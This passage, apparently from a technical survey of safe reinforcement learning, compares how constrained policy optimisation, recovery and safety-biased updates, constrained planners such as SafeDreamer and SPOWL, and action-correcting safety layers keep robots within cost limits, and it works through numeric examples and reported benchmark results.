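If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore permits a policy to exceed its limit by 14 times the cost of spending every step inside a hazard. The same problem appears at other common discount factors:

| Discount factor γ | Allowance above the limit | Largest possible cost |
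|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 54 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5,600 | 200 |

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, where the limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the allowance is smaller than the largest possible cost only if γ is below about 0.88, at which the agent looks only about eight steps ahead.

A smaller ε would tighten the bound, but ε would have to be about 0.007 to bring the allowance down to 10 at γ = 0.99. The trust region can't ensure this, because it limits the policy's average change across states, while ε depends on the worst state. The policy can still change a great deal in a state it rarely visits.

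Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees the new policy stays within the limit, given a safe starting policy and exact estimates. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before checking the limit. They don't use it because the steps would be too small. For example, with γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a current cost 10 units below the limit, a change that left the predicted cost the same could have a KL divergence of at most about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller than the usual trust region. CPO drops the extra term to allow larger steps, but loses most of the guarantee as a result.

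The trust region still helps, because the bound on the error shrinks to zero as δ does. But "near-constraint satisfaction" is a weak guarantee at the settings people use, so the evidence for CPO has to come from experiments.

### Why practice falls short of the theory

In experiments with Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed to fully meet the cost limit on nearly all of the tasks, while Lagrangian methods mostly succeeded, the reverse of the 2017 result. They attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder. Joshua Achiam, who worked on both studies, writes in a thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and prompted the later work on PID control.

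The two studies tested slightly different versions of CPO. In most of the 2017 tasks, the cost included a safety margin: a small network's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This raised the cost before the agent reached danger, and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Ray and colleagues left the predictor out. That probably made CPO look worse, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CPO came close to its limits in 2017 even without the predictor.

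Sampling noise is one source of error. For the simpler Safety Gym robots, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. The policy from the first section that gets stuck in one episode out of 40 has a true mean cost of 25, but such a batch has about a 47% chance of containing no bad episode. CPO then measures a cost of zero and optimizes reward as if the policy were 25 units below the limit. If the batch contains one bad episode, CPO measures a cost of 33 for the same policy and starts reducing the cost.

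Estimates of future cost can also be consistently too low or too high. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) tries to correct underestimates, which make dangerous policies look acceptable. Its version of CPO stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost for returning to similar ones. Overestimates can be harmful too. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting exaggerated the cost gradient b and led to unsafe steps. In the two-parameter example, suppose CPO estimated that cost changed by 20x when it actually changed by 10x. A policy with a cost of 28 would then move only half as far as it should and end up with a cost of 26.5.

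The linear approximation also introduces error. CPO is sensitive to this error because it often chooses updates whose predicted cost is exactly at the limit, so any underestimate puts the policy over. Wagner and colleagues tested the same approximation in their own algorithm and found that it predicted changes in cost accurately. Their estimate of KL divergence was also too high, which made the steps smaller than necessary. But they compared predictions and outcomes on the same batch, so the test couldn't detect noise between batches or a change in the states visited, which are probably more serious problems.

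Recovery can also take a long time. If the limit in the two-parameter example were 0, a policy with a cost of 40 would need four updates to reach it, and each would lower the reward by 4 units. Recent methods still use recovery steps. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quantile of the cost to CPO's constraint to account for rare, high-cost outcomes, but like CPO, it reduces only the cost when a policy violates the constraint.

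### How recovery can lead to a poor policy

Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which recovery makes the agent safe but permanently reduces its reward. In the first state, action a earns a reward and leads to a second state, while action b earns nothing. In the second state, a incurs a cost and b is safe. The environment has no randomness. The best policy takes a and then b, earning the full reward without incurring a cost.

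Let p be the probability of choosing action a in the first state and q the probability of choosing it in the second. Expected reward is proportional to p, and expected cost is proportional to pq. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.5 and the cost limit is 0. No update can reach a cost of exactly zero, because reducing either probability to zero would make the KL divergence infinite in the form that Wagner and colleagues use. CPO therefore stays in recovery forever.

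The recovery step lowers pq as much as the trust region allows. Increasing p would increase the cost and use up some of the trust region, so no recovery step raises p. The agent can therefore never earn more than half of the available reward. Instead, p falls along with q, and with very small steps and γ = 0.99, p settles at about a third while q goes to zero. The agent has learned to stay away from the second state, although it only needed to avoid one action there.

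The trap depends on a limit of exactly zero. With a slightly higher limit, CPO would leave recovery once pq was low enough, and could then raise p again while keeping q low. So the example is a strong argument against using CPO to ban violations altogether, but a weaker one against using it with a limit of 25.

### Requiring only part of the possible reduction

Wagner and colleagues' remedy is safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), which has no separate recovery phase. At each update, the ideal version finds C_min, the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. It then picks the policy in that region with the most reward, subject to

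C(π) ≤ C(πₖ) − β (C(πₖ) − C_min)

The safety bias β is the fraction of the largest achievable cost reduction that each SB-TRPO update must deliver. With β = 1, the update must deliver the full reduction, as CPO does when the limit is zero, whether or not it is in recovery. The one difference is that SB-TRPO picks the policy with the most reward if several tie for the lowest cost. Wagner and colleagues use β = 0.75 in their main experiments.

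In the two-parameter example, the recovery step from a cost of 40 lowered the cost by 10 and the reward by 4. With β = 0.75, the update has to lower the cost by only 7.5, so it can move by (−0.75, 0.66) and lose 1 unit of reward. With β = 0.5, it gains 0.6 units of reward. In the two-state example, an update with β below 1 can reduce the cost by lowering q while leaving p unchanged or even raising it.

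The practical version approximates the ideal update by blending the best step for reward with the best step for reducing cost, using just enough of the second to meet the required reduction. The blended step always stays within the trust region but may not reach its edge. For β = 0.75 in the two-parameter example, it loses 2.75 units of reward, so it keeps less than half of the ideal update's advantage over recovery.

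Wagner and colleagues prove two theorems. The first covers the ideal update in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The cost converges to the lowest achievable value from any starting policy if 0 < β ≤ 1. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best available among policies with that lowest cost. The two-state example shows why the reward result excludes β = 1. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can find the true reward and cost of any policy it considers, and it gives no bound on the number of updates needed to converge.

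The second theorem covers the blended step and assumes exact gradients and a small enough step. Under these assumptions, cost falls whenever its gradient isn't zero. Reward is guaranteed not to fall if β is below 1, the reward gradient isn't zero, and the angle between that gradient and the best cost-reducing step is at most 90°, which means that safety and reward don't conflict locally. The angle in the two-parameter example is 143°, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that reward won't fall there.

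Wagner and colleagues measured the same kind of angle in real training runs, with a cost limit of zero, in a task where the Car robot circles an area without leaving its boundaries. A small update should raise reward if it is at less than 90° to the reward gradient and lower reward if it is at more than 90°. CPO's updates were mostly at around 90° or more to the reward gradient, which suggests that it spent much of its time in recovery. SB-TRPO's were mostly between 60° and 70°. Their angles to the cost-reducing direction were larger than CPO's, but still well below 75°.

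Unlike CPO, SB-TRPO can't target a chosen positive limit and isn't designed to keep the agent safe during training, which Wagner and colleagues assume takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. Its updates also don't account for how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. In the circling task, some policies reached almost zero cost and then violated the boundaries again for a while.

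### Projections and clipped penalties

Other variants simplify CPO's calculation. Projection-based CPO, covered in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, takes a step to increase reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest point that satisfies the predicted constraint. In the two-parameter example, starting from a cost of 22, it would step to (0.80, 0.60) and then back to (0.30, 0.60), for a gain of 3.0 compared with CPO's 4.1. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) object in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that projection methods often can't guarantee the best policy.

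Clipped-penalty methods replace the constraint with a penalty on predicted excess cost and the trust region with clipping. For each recorded action, they compute the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, changing it further in the favourable direction no longer improves the objective. These methods don't need the matrix H and can update the policy on small portions of a batch.

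Hazra and colleagues use a penalty of this kind but add a bonus for staying inside the limit. If x is the predicted excess over the limit, their penalty is proportional to x when x is positive and to α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x is negative. For α = 1, a policy 0.5 units inside the limit gets a bonus of 0.39, and one 3 units inside gets 0.95. The bonus stays below 1, so the agent gains little by being extremely cautious.

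Hazra and colleagues present a theorem that a large enough penalty factor gives the same solution as the constrained problem. This claim seems too strong, because the bonus can move the best policy away from the limit. If each unit of cost adds 2 units of reward, a penalty factor of 4 with α = 1 makes the policy stop about 0.7 units below the limit. Their second theorem does allow for some loss of reward.

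*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies, but if the policy still ends up over the limit, the algorithm needs a recovery phase in which the policy doesn't learn from reward. A follow-up method by Milosevic and colleagues, which has a receding barrier, uses a clipped penalty that lets each update use only a fraction of the room left below the limit. With a fraction of one half and 10 units of room, the first update can add 5 units of predicted cost and the next 2.5. If the policy exceeds the limit anyway, the penalty applies to the excess while the policy continues to learn from reward, so the method doesn't need a recovery phase.

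## How is a limit enforced while planning inside a learned model?

CPO and Lagrangian methods train a policy until its average cost is acceptable. A constrained planner instead applies the limit at every decision, discarding candidate plans whose predicted cost is too high before it compares the rewards of the rest. This causes problems when every candidate exceeds the limit or when a danger lies beyond the last step of the plan.

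### The constrained cross-entropy method

Most constrained planners use a version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples new plans around the best few of the last batch (the elites). In *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wen and Topcu (2018) changed the rule for picking elites so that cost comes before reward. They argue that a solution that earns a little less than the best is usually acceptable, while one that slightly exceeds a safety limit may have serious consequences.

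Applied to action sequences, the method works as follows.

1. The planner keeps a bell curve for each action in the sequence, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It draws N sequences from these curves.
2. The world model predicts the total reward and total cost of each sequence.
3. If at least k sequences are within the cost limit, the planner ranks those by reward and keeps the top k.
4. If fewer than k are within the limit, it ranks all N by cost and keeps the k cheapest, ignoring reward.
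5. It sets μ and σ to the mean and standard deviation of the elites' actions and draws a new batch. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot carries out the first action.

The designer doesn't have to guess a weight, because the procedure never trades reward against cost.

Wen and Topcu's own version sampled whole policies, each a small neural network, and ran them in a simulator rather than a learned world model to measure reward and cost. They proved that the search converges under some technical assumptions, though possibly to a local optimum. In their tests, a simulated robot had 30 steps to move around an area with a goal region and a bad region. The method found policies within the limit on all four tasks. CPO needed far more samples or settled on a policy that broke the limit.

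One task required that, in at least half of its episodes, the robot reach the goal without entering the bad region. A fixed penalty weight of 100 produced policies that either failed this requirement or far exceeded it. The constrained method's policy earned more reward than any of the fixed-weight policies that met the requirement. Similarly, in the earlier example with three plans, no weight made the planner choose the compromise.

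### One round with six plans

Suppose the wheeled robot samples six plans that differ only in how far they steer from the straight line to the goal. The limit allows each plan at most one predicted step inside the hazard, and the planner keeps two elites.

| Plan | Steering | Predicted reward | Predicted steps in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Straight ahead | 0.90 | 3 |
| B | 10° left | 0.85 | 2 |
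| C | 20° left | 0.75 | 1 |
| D | 30° left | 0.60 | 0 |
| E | 40° left | 0.40 | 0 |
| F | 10° right | 0.80 | 3 |

Plans C, D and E are within the limit, and the two with the most reward, C and D, are the elites. The planner therefore sets the mean to 25° left and the standard deviation to 5°, so most candidates in the next round will steer between 15° and 35° left. Without the limit, the elites would be A and B, and the search would converge on a path through the hazard.

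A soft penalty of 0.2 per hazard step would also make C and D the elites, but a penalty of 0.05 would favour A and B.

### Filtering compared with a large penalty

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to action sequences in a learned model. Four or five neural networks predict the robot's motion, and a separate classifier predicts whether each resulting state is unsafe. A plan passes only if the classifier predicts no unsafe state under any of the networks, which leaves some margin for model error. The planner samples 500 plans of eight steps each and keeps up to 12 elites.

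Liu and colleagues compared the filter with planners that used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty for violations. They counted violations in the first 10,000 training steps on Safety Gym's goal tasks and averaged the counts over three runs.

| Task | Filter | Penalty, cross-entropy search | Penalty, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, fewer obstacles | 16 | 184 | 169 |
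| Point robot, more obstacles | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, fewer obstacles | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, more obstacles | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The filter earned slightly less reward. Liu and colleagues attribute its lower violation count to how it behaves near a hazard, where few sampled plans are safe. If only 5 of the 500 are safe, the filter keeps just those 5. A penalty planner still needs 12 elites, so it adds 7 unsafe plans to the 5 safe ones, and the average of all 12 shifts the next batch towards the hazard.

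If this explanation is right, much of the benefit comes from allowing a shorter list of elites. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because the planner would still fill all 12 places. But a planner that uses a penalty could also leave places empty when the remaining plans score badly. Wen and Topcu's original rule has the same weakness as the penalty, because it fills the list with over-limit plans whenever fewer than k plans are within the limit.

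The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the filter discounts future cost by a factor of 0.4 per step, while the cross-entropy planner with a penalty uses 0.98. Since the limit is zero, this doesn't change which plans pass. But when none pass, the filter gives a violation five steps later only about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so it strongly favors plans that delay the violation.

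Averaging the elites can produce an unsafe plan even if all of them are safe. If one elite steers 30° left around the hazard and the other 30° right, their mean goes straight through it. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by returning the best candidate that the model has scored. SafeDreamer instead draws a new sequence from the final bell curves, so the robot begins a plan that hasn't passed the filter, although it will usually be close to ones that have.

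### When no plan is within the limit

A gust of wind, a slippery floor or an earlier prediction error can put a robot in a state where every available plan breaks the limit. A rule that only excludes plans then leaves the planner with none to choose from, so the designer has to add a second rule for this case.

When the planner finds no plan that meets the limit, the simplest option is to stop. In Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, episodes begin with the robot clear of obstacles, and Huang and colleagues note that staying still is a trivial way to keep it safe. Stopping can fail elsewhere, because a fast car needs room to brake and a moving obstacle can hit a parked robot. Another option is to hand control to a fallback, such as a policy trained to be cautious. This helps only if the fallback works in the situations where planning fails, which are likely to be unusual. The cross-entropy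 planners use the lowest-cost plans they have found.

Engineers who use model predictive control often relax the limit instead. They add a slack variable ε, which measures how far a plan exceeds the limit, and charge for it:

maximise  reward − κε   subject to  cost ≤ d + ε,  ε ≥ 0

Any plan satisfies the softened limit if ε is large enough, so the planner always has a solution. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) treats the edges of a race track this way. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) softens most of the limits in a controller for a simulated chemical reactor, because disturbances and model errors could otherwise leave the controller with no command to send.

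*BP-MPC* (2023) softens limits on the system's state but keeps limits on its inputs hard, since a controller can always satisfy input limits. For example, a planner can always choose a motor command within the motor's range, but it can't choose the robot's current position, which may already violate a limit.

The slack penalty is the exact penalty on excess cost described earlier, so a large enough weight κ gives the same result as the hard constraint whenever some plan meets the limit. Among the six plans, C is the best one within the limit, and the planner chooses it for any κ above 0.1.

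A penalty κ that exactly reproduces the hard constraint in normal conditions can be too low when every plan breaks the limit. Suppose the robot has slid into the hazard, so each plan spends two more steps inside than before. Plans D and E now spend the fewest steps there, at two each. With κ = 0.12, plan C scores 0.75 − 0.24 = 0.51 and D scores 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48, so the robot picks C and spends an avoidable third step in the hazard. It picks D only if κ is above 0.15.

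Slack thus turns a hard constraint into a soft one, although this changes the planner's behavior only when it can't meet the limit. A very large penalty on slack isn't entirely safe either, and *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large penalty term does harm.

### SafeDreamer's three variants

SafeDreamer combines a filter with a Lagrange multiplier. Huang and colleagues built it on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns a world model and trains a policy on imagined experience. Their world model predicts future latent states and, from each, the observation, reward and cost. They tested three variants, named for online or background safety-reward planning.

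| Variant | Searches at each decision | Filters plans | Weights cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Yes | Yes | No |
| OSRP-Lag | Yes | Yes | Yes, when ranking the plans that pass |
| BSRP-Lag | No | No | Yes, while training the policy |

OSRP uses the constrained cross-entropy method. It samples 500 plans of 15 steps from bell curves, refits the curves six times, and ranks the plans that meet the cost limit by predicted reward. On tasks where the agent gets sensor readings instead of images, a policy trained only for reward adds a few more candidates, which keeps the search from becoming too conservative.

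To apply a limit on a whole episode to a 15-step plan, the filter multiplies the plan's average predicted cost per step by the length of the episode. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 for image tasks. This sounds like permission for two unsafe steps, but over 1,000 steps it requires

(plan's predicted cost / 15) × 1,000 < 2

so a plan's total predicted cost must be below 0.03. A plan with one certain hazard step comes out at 67 and fails. The limit of 2 is really an allowance for small errors in the cost model, which predicts a slightly positive cost even when the robot is completely safe. With a limit of 0, no plan might ever pass, and the planner would always minimise cost and ignore the task. On tasks with sensor readings, Huang and colleagues calculated cost from the reconstructed observation and could set the limit to 0.

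### Dangers beyond the end of the plan

Even a 15-step plan that avoids every hazard can end in a trap, so OSRP-Lag adds a cost critic. Starting from the end of the plan and working backwards, it estimates the cost still to come from each state as

K(sₜ) = c(sₜ) + γ [ (1 − m) V(sₜ₊₁) + m K(sₜ₊₁) ]

where c is the predicted cost of the current state and V is the critic's estimate. At the last state, K equals V. The number m sets how much to rely on the step-by-step predictions instead of the critic, and Huang and colleagues use 0.95. OSRP-Lag then ranks the plans that pass the filter by predicted reward minus λK.

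Suppose two plans have no predicted cost within 15 steps, and the planner scores each as its gain minus λK. The first gains 0.9 but ends among hazards, where K is 5. The second gains 0.6 and ends in the open, where K is 0, so it scores 0.6 whatever λ is. With λ = 0.1, the first scores 0.4 and the planner chooses the second. With λ = 0.05, the first scores 0.65 and the planner chooses it instead. A PID controller adjusts λ using the costs of real episodes, up to a cap of 0.1.

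OSRP-Lag therefore puts a hard constraint on dangers it predicts within the plan and a soft penalty on dangers both within and beyond it. Huang and colleagues leave the critic out of the filter because its estimates can be wrong, and a consistent overestimate could make the filter reject every plan. When the critic is used only in ranking plans, the same error makes the robot more cautious but still leaves it with a plan. The drawback is that the planner can drive the robot into a trap just beyond the horizon if the reward is high enough.

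BSRP-Lag has no filter, so its safety depends on the weight on cost, which an augmented Lagrangian adjusts while the policy trains.

### What SafeDreamer achieved

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images. In four of them, a simple robot called Point had to reach goals at two levels of clutter, push a box, and press buttons among moving obstacles. In the fifth, the Car robot had to reach goals. After 2 million training steps, the BSRP-Lag variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent that also combines a world model with a Lagrangian method, and incurred 94.3% less cost. BSRP-Lag neither searches nor filters when it acts, so this result, SafeDreamer's best known, is evidence for training inside a good world model but provides little evidence about constrained planning.

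The online variants did better on some tasks and worse on others. OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag on the button task, perhaps because it could predict where the moving obstacles were going. On the box task, the robot does best by wedging its head into a gap in the box and pushing quickly. BSRP-Lag learned this over many updates, while the online variants struggled to find it in a short search. In the more cluttered goal task, OSRP-Lag's critic made it more cautious than OSRP.

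Huang and colleagues also tested a constrained planner that used the simulator as its world model, so its predictions were perfect. It looked 15 steps ahead and had no critic. It still struggled to stay safe on the button task, which shows that an accurate model isn't enough. Huang and colleagues blame the missing cost critic. They may be right, but OSRP's filter and ranking don't use a cost critic either. The simulator is also slow to run, so the planner sampled only 150 plans per round, and this narrow search may have caused some of its failures.

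Huang and colleagues ran ablations that changed one part of BSRP-Lag at a time, and the results suggest that safety depends heavily on what the latent state contains. When they stopped training the model to reconstruct its observations, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. A larger latent state reduced cost more. Giving unsafe examples more weight when training the cost model also seemed to help, probably because such examples are rare. Lowering the cost limit brought cost closer to zero but tended to reduce reward.

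Reducing cost sacrificed much more reward in some environments than in others. In a car-racing game where a skidding wheel counted as a cost, BSRP-Lag cut the average cost from DreamerV3's 580 to 0.04 and lost only about 1.5% of the reward. On a race track with barriers, it cut cost from 56 to 0.4 but lost about 21% of the reward. A driver can avoid skidding by driving more smoothly, but avoiding barriers may require a slower or longer route.

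### A limit that adapts to the policy

A fixed limit can be hard to use while an agent is still learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) studied this with a planner that looks only three steps ahead. When the planner's cost estimates included a critic, they started high because the early policy was unsafe. Almost no plans passed a low limit, so the robot barely explored, but violations rose steeply when the limit was higher.

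Leaving out the critic caused the opposite problem: a limit of one violation per three-step plan was too loose. Latyshev and colleagues calculate that it allows about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Much smaller limits kept the robot safe but greatly reduced its reward.

Their method, SPOWL, uses both a weight and a filter. It trains a cautious policy with an augmented Lagrangian and derives the planner's limit from that policy at every decision:

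1. The world model predicts the reward and cost of several plans that follow the policy.
2. The planner averages these rewards and costs.
3. A new plan passes only if its reward is at least the average and its cost is at most the average.
4. If no plan passes, the planner falls back on the policy's own plans.
5. Before acting, SPOWL compares the planned action with the policy's action. It uses the planned one only if the critics estimate at least as much future reward and no more future cost.

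This filter always has a fallback, and it becomes stricter as the policy becomes safer. But it doesn't set a fixed limit on cost. If the policy's plans have an average predicted cost of 40, a plan with a predicted cost of 39 can pass. SPOWL's safety therefore depends largely on the soft penalty used to train the policy, and the filter is meant to keep planning from making the agent less safe.

Latyshev and colleagues trained SPOWL, SafeDreamer and TD-MPC2 for 5 million steps. SPOWL's world model is based on TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores cost. Each cell gives reward and then cost per episode.

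| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Point, goal with more obstacles | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Point, push | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
| Point, buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Car, goal | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| Doggo, goal | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |
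| Ant, goal | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

SPOWL earned far more reward than SafeDreamer on every task, but SafeDreamer had the lower cost on five of the seven. On several of those five, SafeDreamer hardly did the task, so its low cost isn't much of an achievement. The comparison may understate SafeDreamer's performance. Latyshev and colleagues gave every method lidar and motion readings, while Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests on images and changed the readings in the others to make them easier to predict. On the Ant task, SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and some ended sooner.

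More than 60% of the actions SPOWL took came from planning. Planning helped most when the robot was easy to model or had to push an object, while the policy learned faster on the four-legged Doggo robot. On the box task, combining the two did much better than using either alone.

Latyshev and colleagues also found that training their model to reconstruct its observations lowered reward without making the agent safer, the opposite of SafeDreamer's result. This may be because the agents had different inputs. Lidar readings already give the distances to nearby obstacles, while a model that learns from images has to learn which details matter, and reconstruction makes it keep more of them.

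### Replacing the weight with a learned score

After filtering, a planner still has to rank the remaining plans, which may differ in cost as well as reward. OSRP ignores the differences in cost, while OSRP-Lag weights them. *Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* (ICML 2026) uses a learned score. Its method, USB-RL, removes unsafe imagined actions and then ranks the rest by this score, so it applies the limit first as a filter and then as a kind of flexible weight. The paper reports strong returns and substantially fewer violations on robot-control and driving benchmarks.

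The agent learns the score by comparing pairs of long-run outcomes, without human labels. It assumes only that more reward is better and more cost is worse, so an outcome with a reward of 8 and a cost of 1 beats one with a reward of 6 and a cost of 3. Unlike a weighted sum, the score can be nonlinear, so in the earlier three-plan example it could rank the compromise highest, which no fixed weight does.

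However, these assumptions don't determine whether a reward of 8 with a cost of 3 is better than a reward of 6 with a cost of 1, which is the kind of choice a weight is supposed to settle. Without human labels, the answer depends on the agent's experience and how the network generalises from it, and it may not match what the designer would choose. Removing unsafe actions first limits the damage a bad score can do.

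### A weight inside a video world model

*SafeDojo*, published in June 2026, trains vision-language-action models for robot arms and enforces its limit only through a weighted cost during training. For each situation, the method simulates 16 attempts in its video world model, and a small network predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. Training favours the attempts with more predicted task success and less predicted cost than the others, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the cost. The finished policy acts without checking its plans.

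The tests placed obstacles near the object the arm had to handle (Level I) or farther away, in the path of its movement (Level II). SafeDojo trained only on Level I. It completed 53.25% of Level I attempts without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, which uses a multiplier but no world model. On Level II the two were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.5%. On real robots, SafeDojo had the best average over five tasks, completing 70% of attempts without a collision, though there were few trials.

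In *SafeDojo*, the multiplier behaves much like a fixed penalty because training lasts only 20 to 100 policy updates. Each update can lower the multiplier by at most 0.01, so going from 0.6 to 0.2 would take at least 40 updates even if predicted cost were zero. Success therefore depends heavily on the starting value. On one task, the rate of success without collisions was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

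An attempt can also stay within the limit when contact is certain. *SafeDojo* defines the cost of an attempt as the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities and sets the limit at 0.2. An attempt with three steps of certain contact and no risk at any other step therefore has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19. The selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, but *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't establish that the robot meets the original cost limit in deployment.

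## Can a safety layer make a limit hold at every step?

A safety layer corrects unsafe actions just before the robot carries them out. It can work with any planner or policy, including one like SafeDojo's that acts without checking its plans. The earliest version predicts only one step ahead, which is enough for some machines. But a robot with momentum can take an action that is safe now yet makes a collision unavoidable a second later. Later versions also check that the robot can still stay safe after the action.

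### The smallest change that meets the limit

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues introduced the safety layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). They wanted reinforcement learning to run on equipment such as data-centre cooling units, where temperatures and pressures must stay below certain thresholds even during training. Their cost c is a physical reading of this kind, which changes smoothly, instead of a 0 or 1 for each step. The layer predicts the next reading as

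c_next ≈ c + g · a

The action a is a list of numbers, such as motor commands, and g lists how much the cost rises for each unit increase in each number. A small neural network calculates g from the current state. It learns from recorded steps by reducing the squared difference between the predicted and actual reading.

The layer then finds the closest action to the proposed one, a_prop, that keeps the predicted cost within the limit d:

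minimise ½ ‖a − a_prop‖²  subject to  c + g · a ≤ d

If the proposed action meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise it has to lower the predicted cost by the excess, c + g · a_prop − d. A change of a given size lowers the cost most if it points directly against g, so the smallest sufficient change has the form −λg. Such a change lowers the predicted cost by λ(g · g), and setting this equal to the excess gives

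λ = max(0, (c + g · a_prop − d) / (g · g)),   a = a_prop − λg

Suppose the proposed action is 1, the sensitivity g is 0.5, the cost is 0.3 and the limit is 0.6. The predicted cost is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is 0.2 too high. Dividing this excess by 0.5² gives λ = 0.8, so the corrected action is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and its predicted cost is 0.6, equal to the limit. With the same cost and limit but two motors, sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.4, and a proposed command of 1 for each, the layer would lower the commands to 0.52 and 0.36, cutting the second more because it has more effect on the cost.

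The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which the layer solves for exactly at every step. The calculation takes a few lines of code.

With several limits, the layer calculates λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is correct if at most one limit requires a change at a time. In a corner, moving away from one wall could leave the robot heading into the other. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble with corners in their tests, but suggest treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single reading if corners do cause problems.

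### What the layer achieved in 2018

The tests used four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it fired the engines of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. For each task, the agent first took random actions for 1,000 episodes to provide training data for g.

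DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, never broke a limit in its evaluation episodes when it used the safety layer, across ten random seeds per task. Dalal and colleagues also tried DDPG with a soft penalty for coming near a boundary, using six widths for the penalty zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target. The others kept hitting walls, which ended the episode before they could find it.

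The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 random episodes, any of which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues argue that engineers could collect such data safely because real plants often have a cautious backup controller that takes over near the limit.

They also found that varied data mattered more to the safety layer than a low prediction error in g. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, g fitted the data more closely, but the layer worked less well than when the agent took a new random action at each step.

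Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adapted the layer to simulated driving in *SafeRL-Kit*. They trained g alongside the policy, because a trained policy reaches situations that random actions rarely produce. They left the layer off at first so that it wouldn't make meaningless corrections based on an untrained g. They used the usual cost of 0 or 1, which doesn't suit a linear prediction well because it stays at 0 as the car approaches an obstacle.

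### When no safe action is left

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s, can brake at up to 1 m/s², and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. It needs 2 metres to stop. A safety layer that checks only the next step predicts a collision only when the wall is about 0.2 metres away, and stopping in that distance would take ten times the robot's maximum deceleration. The formula still returns an action because it doesn't limit the action's size, but the motors can't carry it out.

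Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by setting the safety layer's limit inside the true one. In the ball task, the layer began correcting at a tenth of the range from each edge, and in the spaceship task at a twentieth of the corridor's width. A fixed margin has to cover the stopping distance at top speed, and doubling the speed quadruples that distance. A margin wide enough for a fast robot therefore keeps a slow one out of places it could visit safely. Wang and colleagues point out that a delay in carrying out a command can also leave too little time to stop. At 2 metres per second, a half-second delay adds a metre to the stopping distance, and the margin has to cover that too.

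Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, call this passing a "point of no return" and count every state beyond it as unsafe. These are the irrecoverable states that Thomas and colleagues handled with a large penalty. The remaining states form a controlled-invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some action keeps the robot in it. For the robot and the wall, the set contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves enough room to brake. A filter that never lets the robot leave such a set makes the limit hold at every step. Shields, control barrier functions and predictive safety filters represent the set in different ways.

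### Shields

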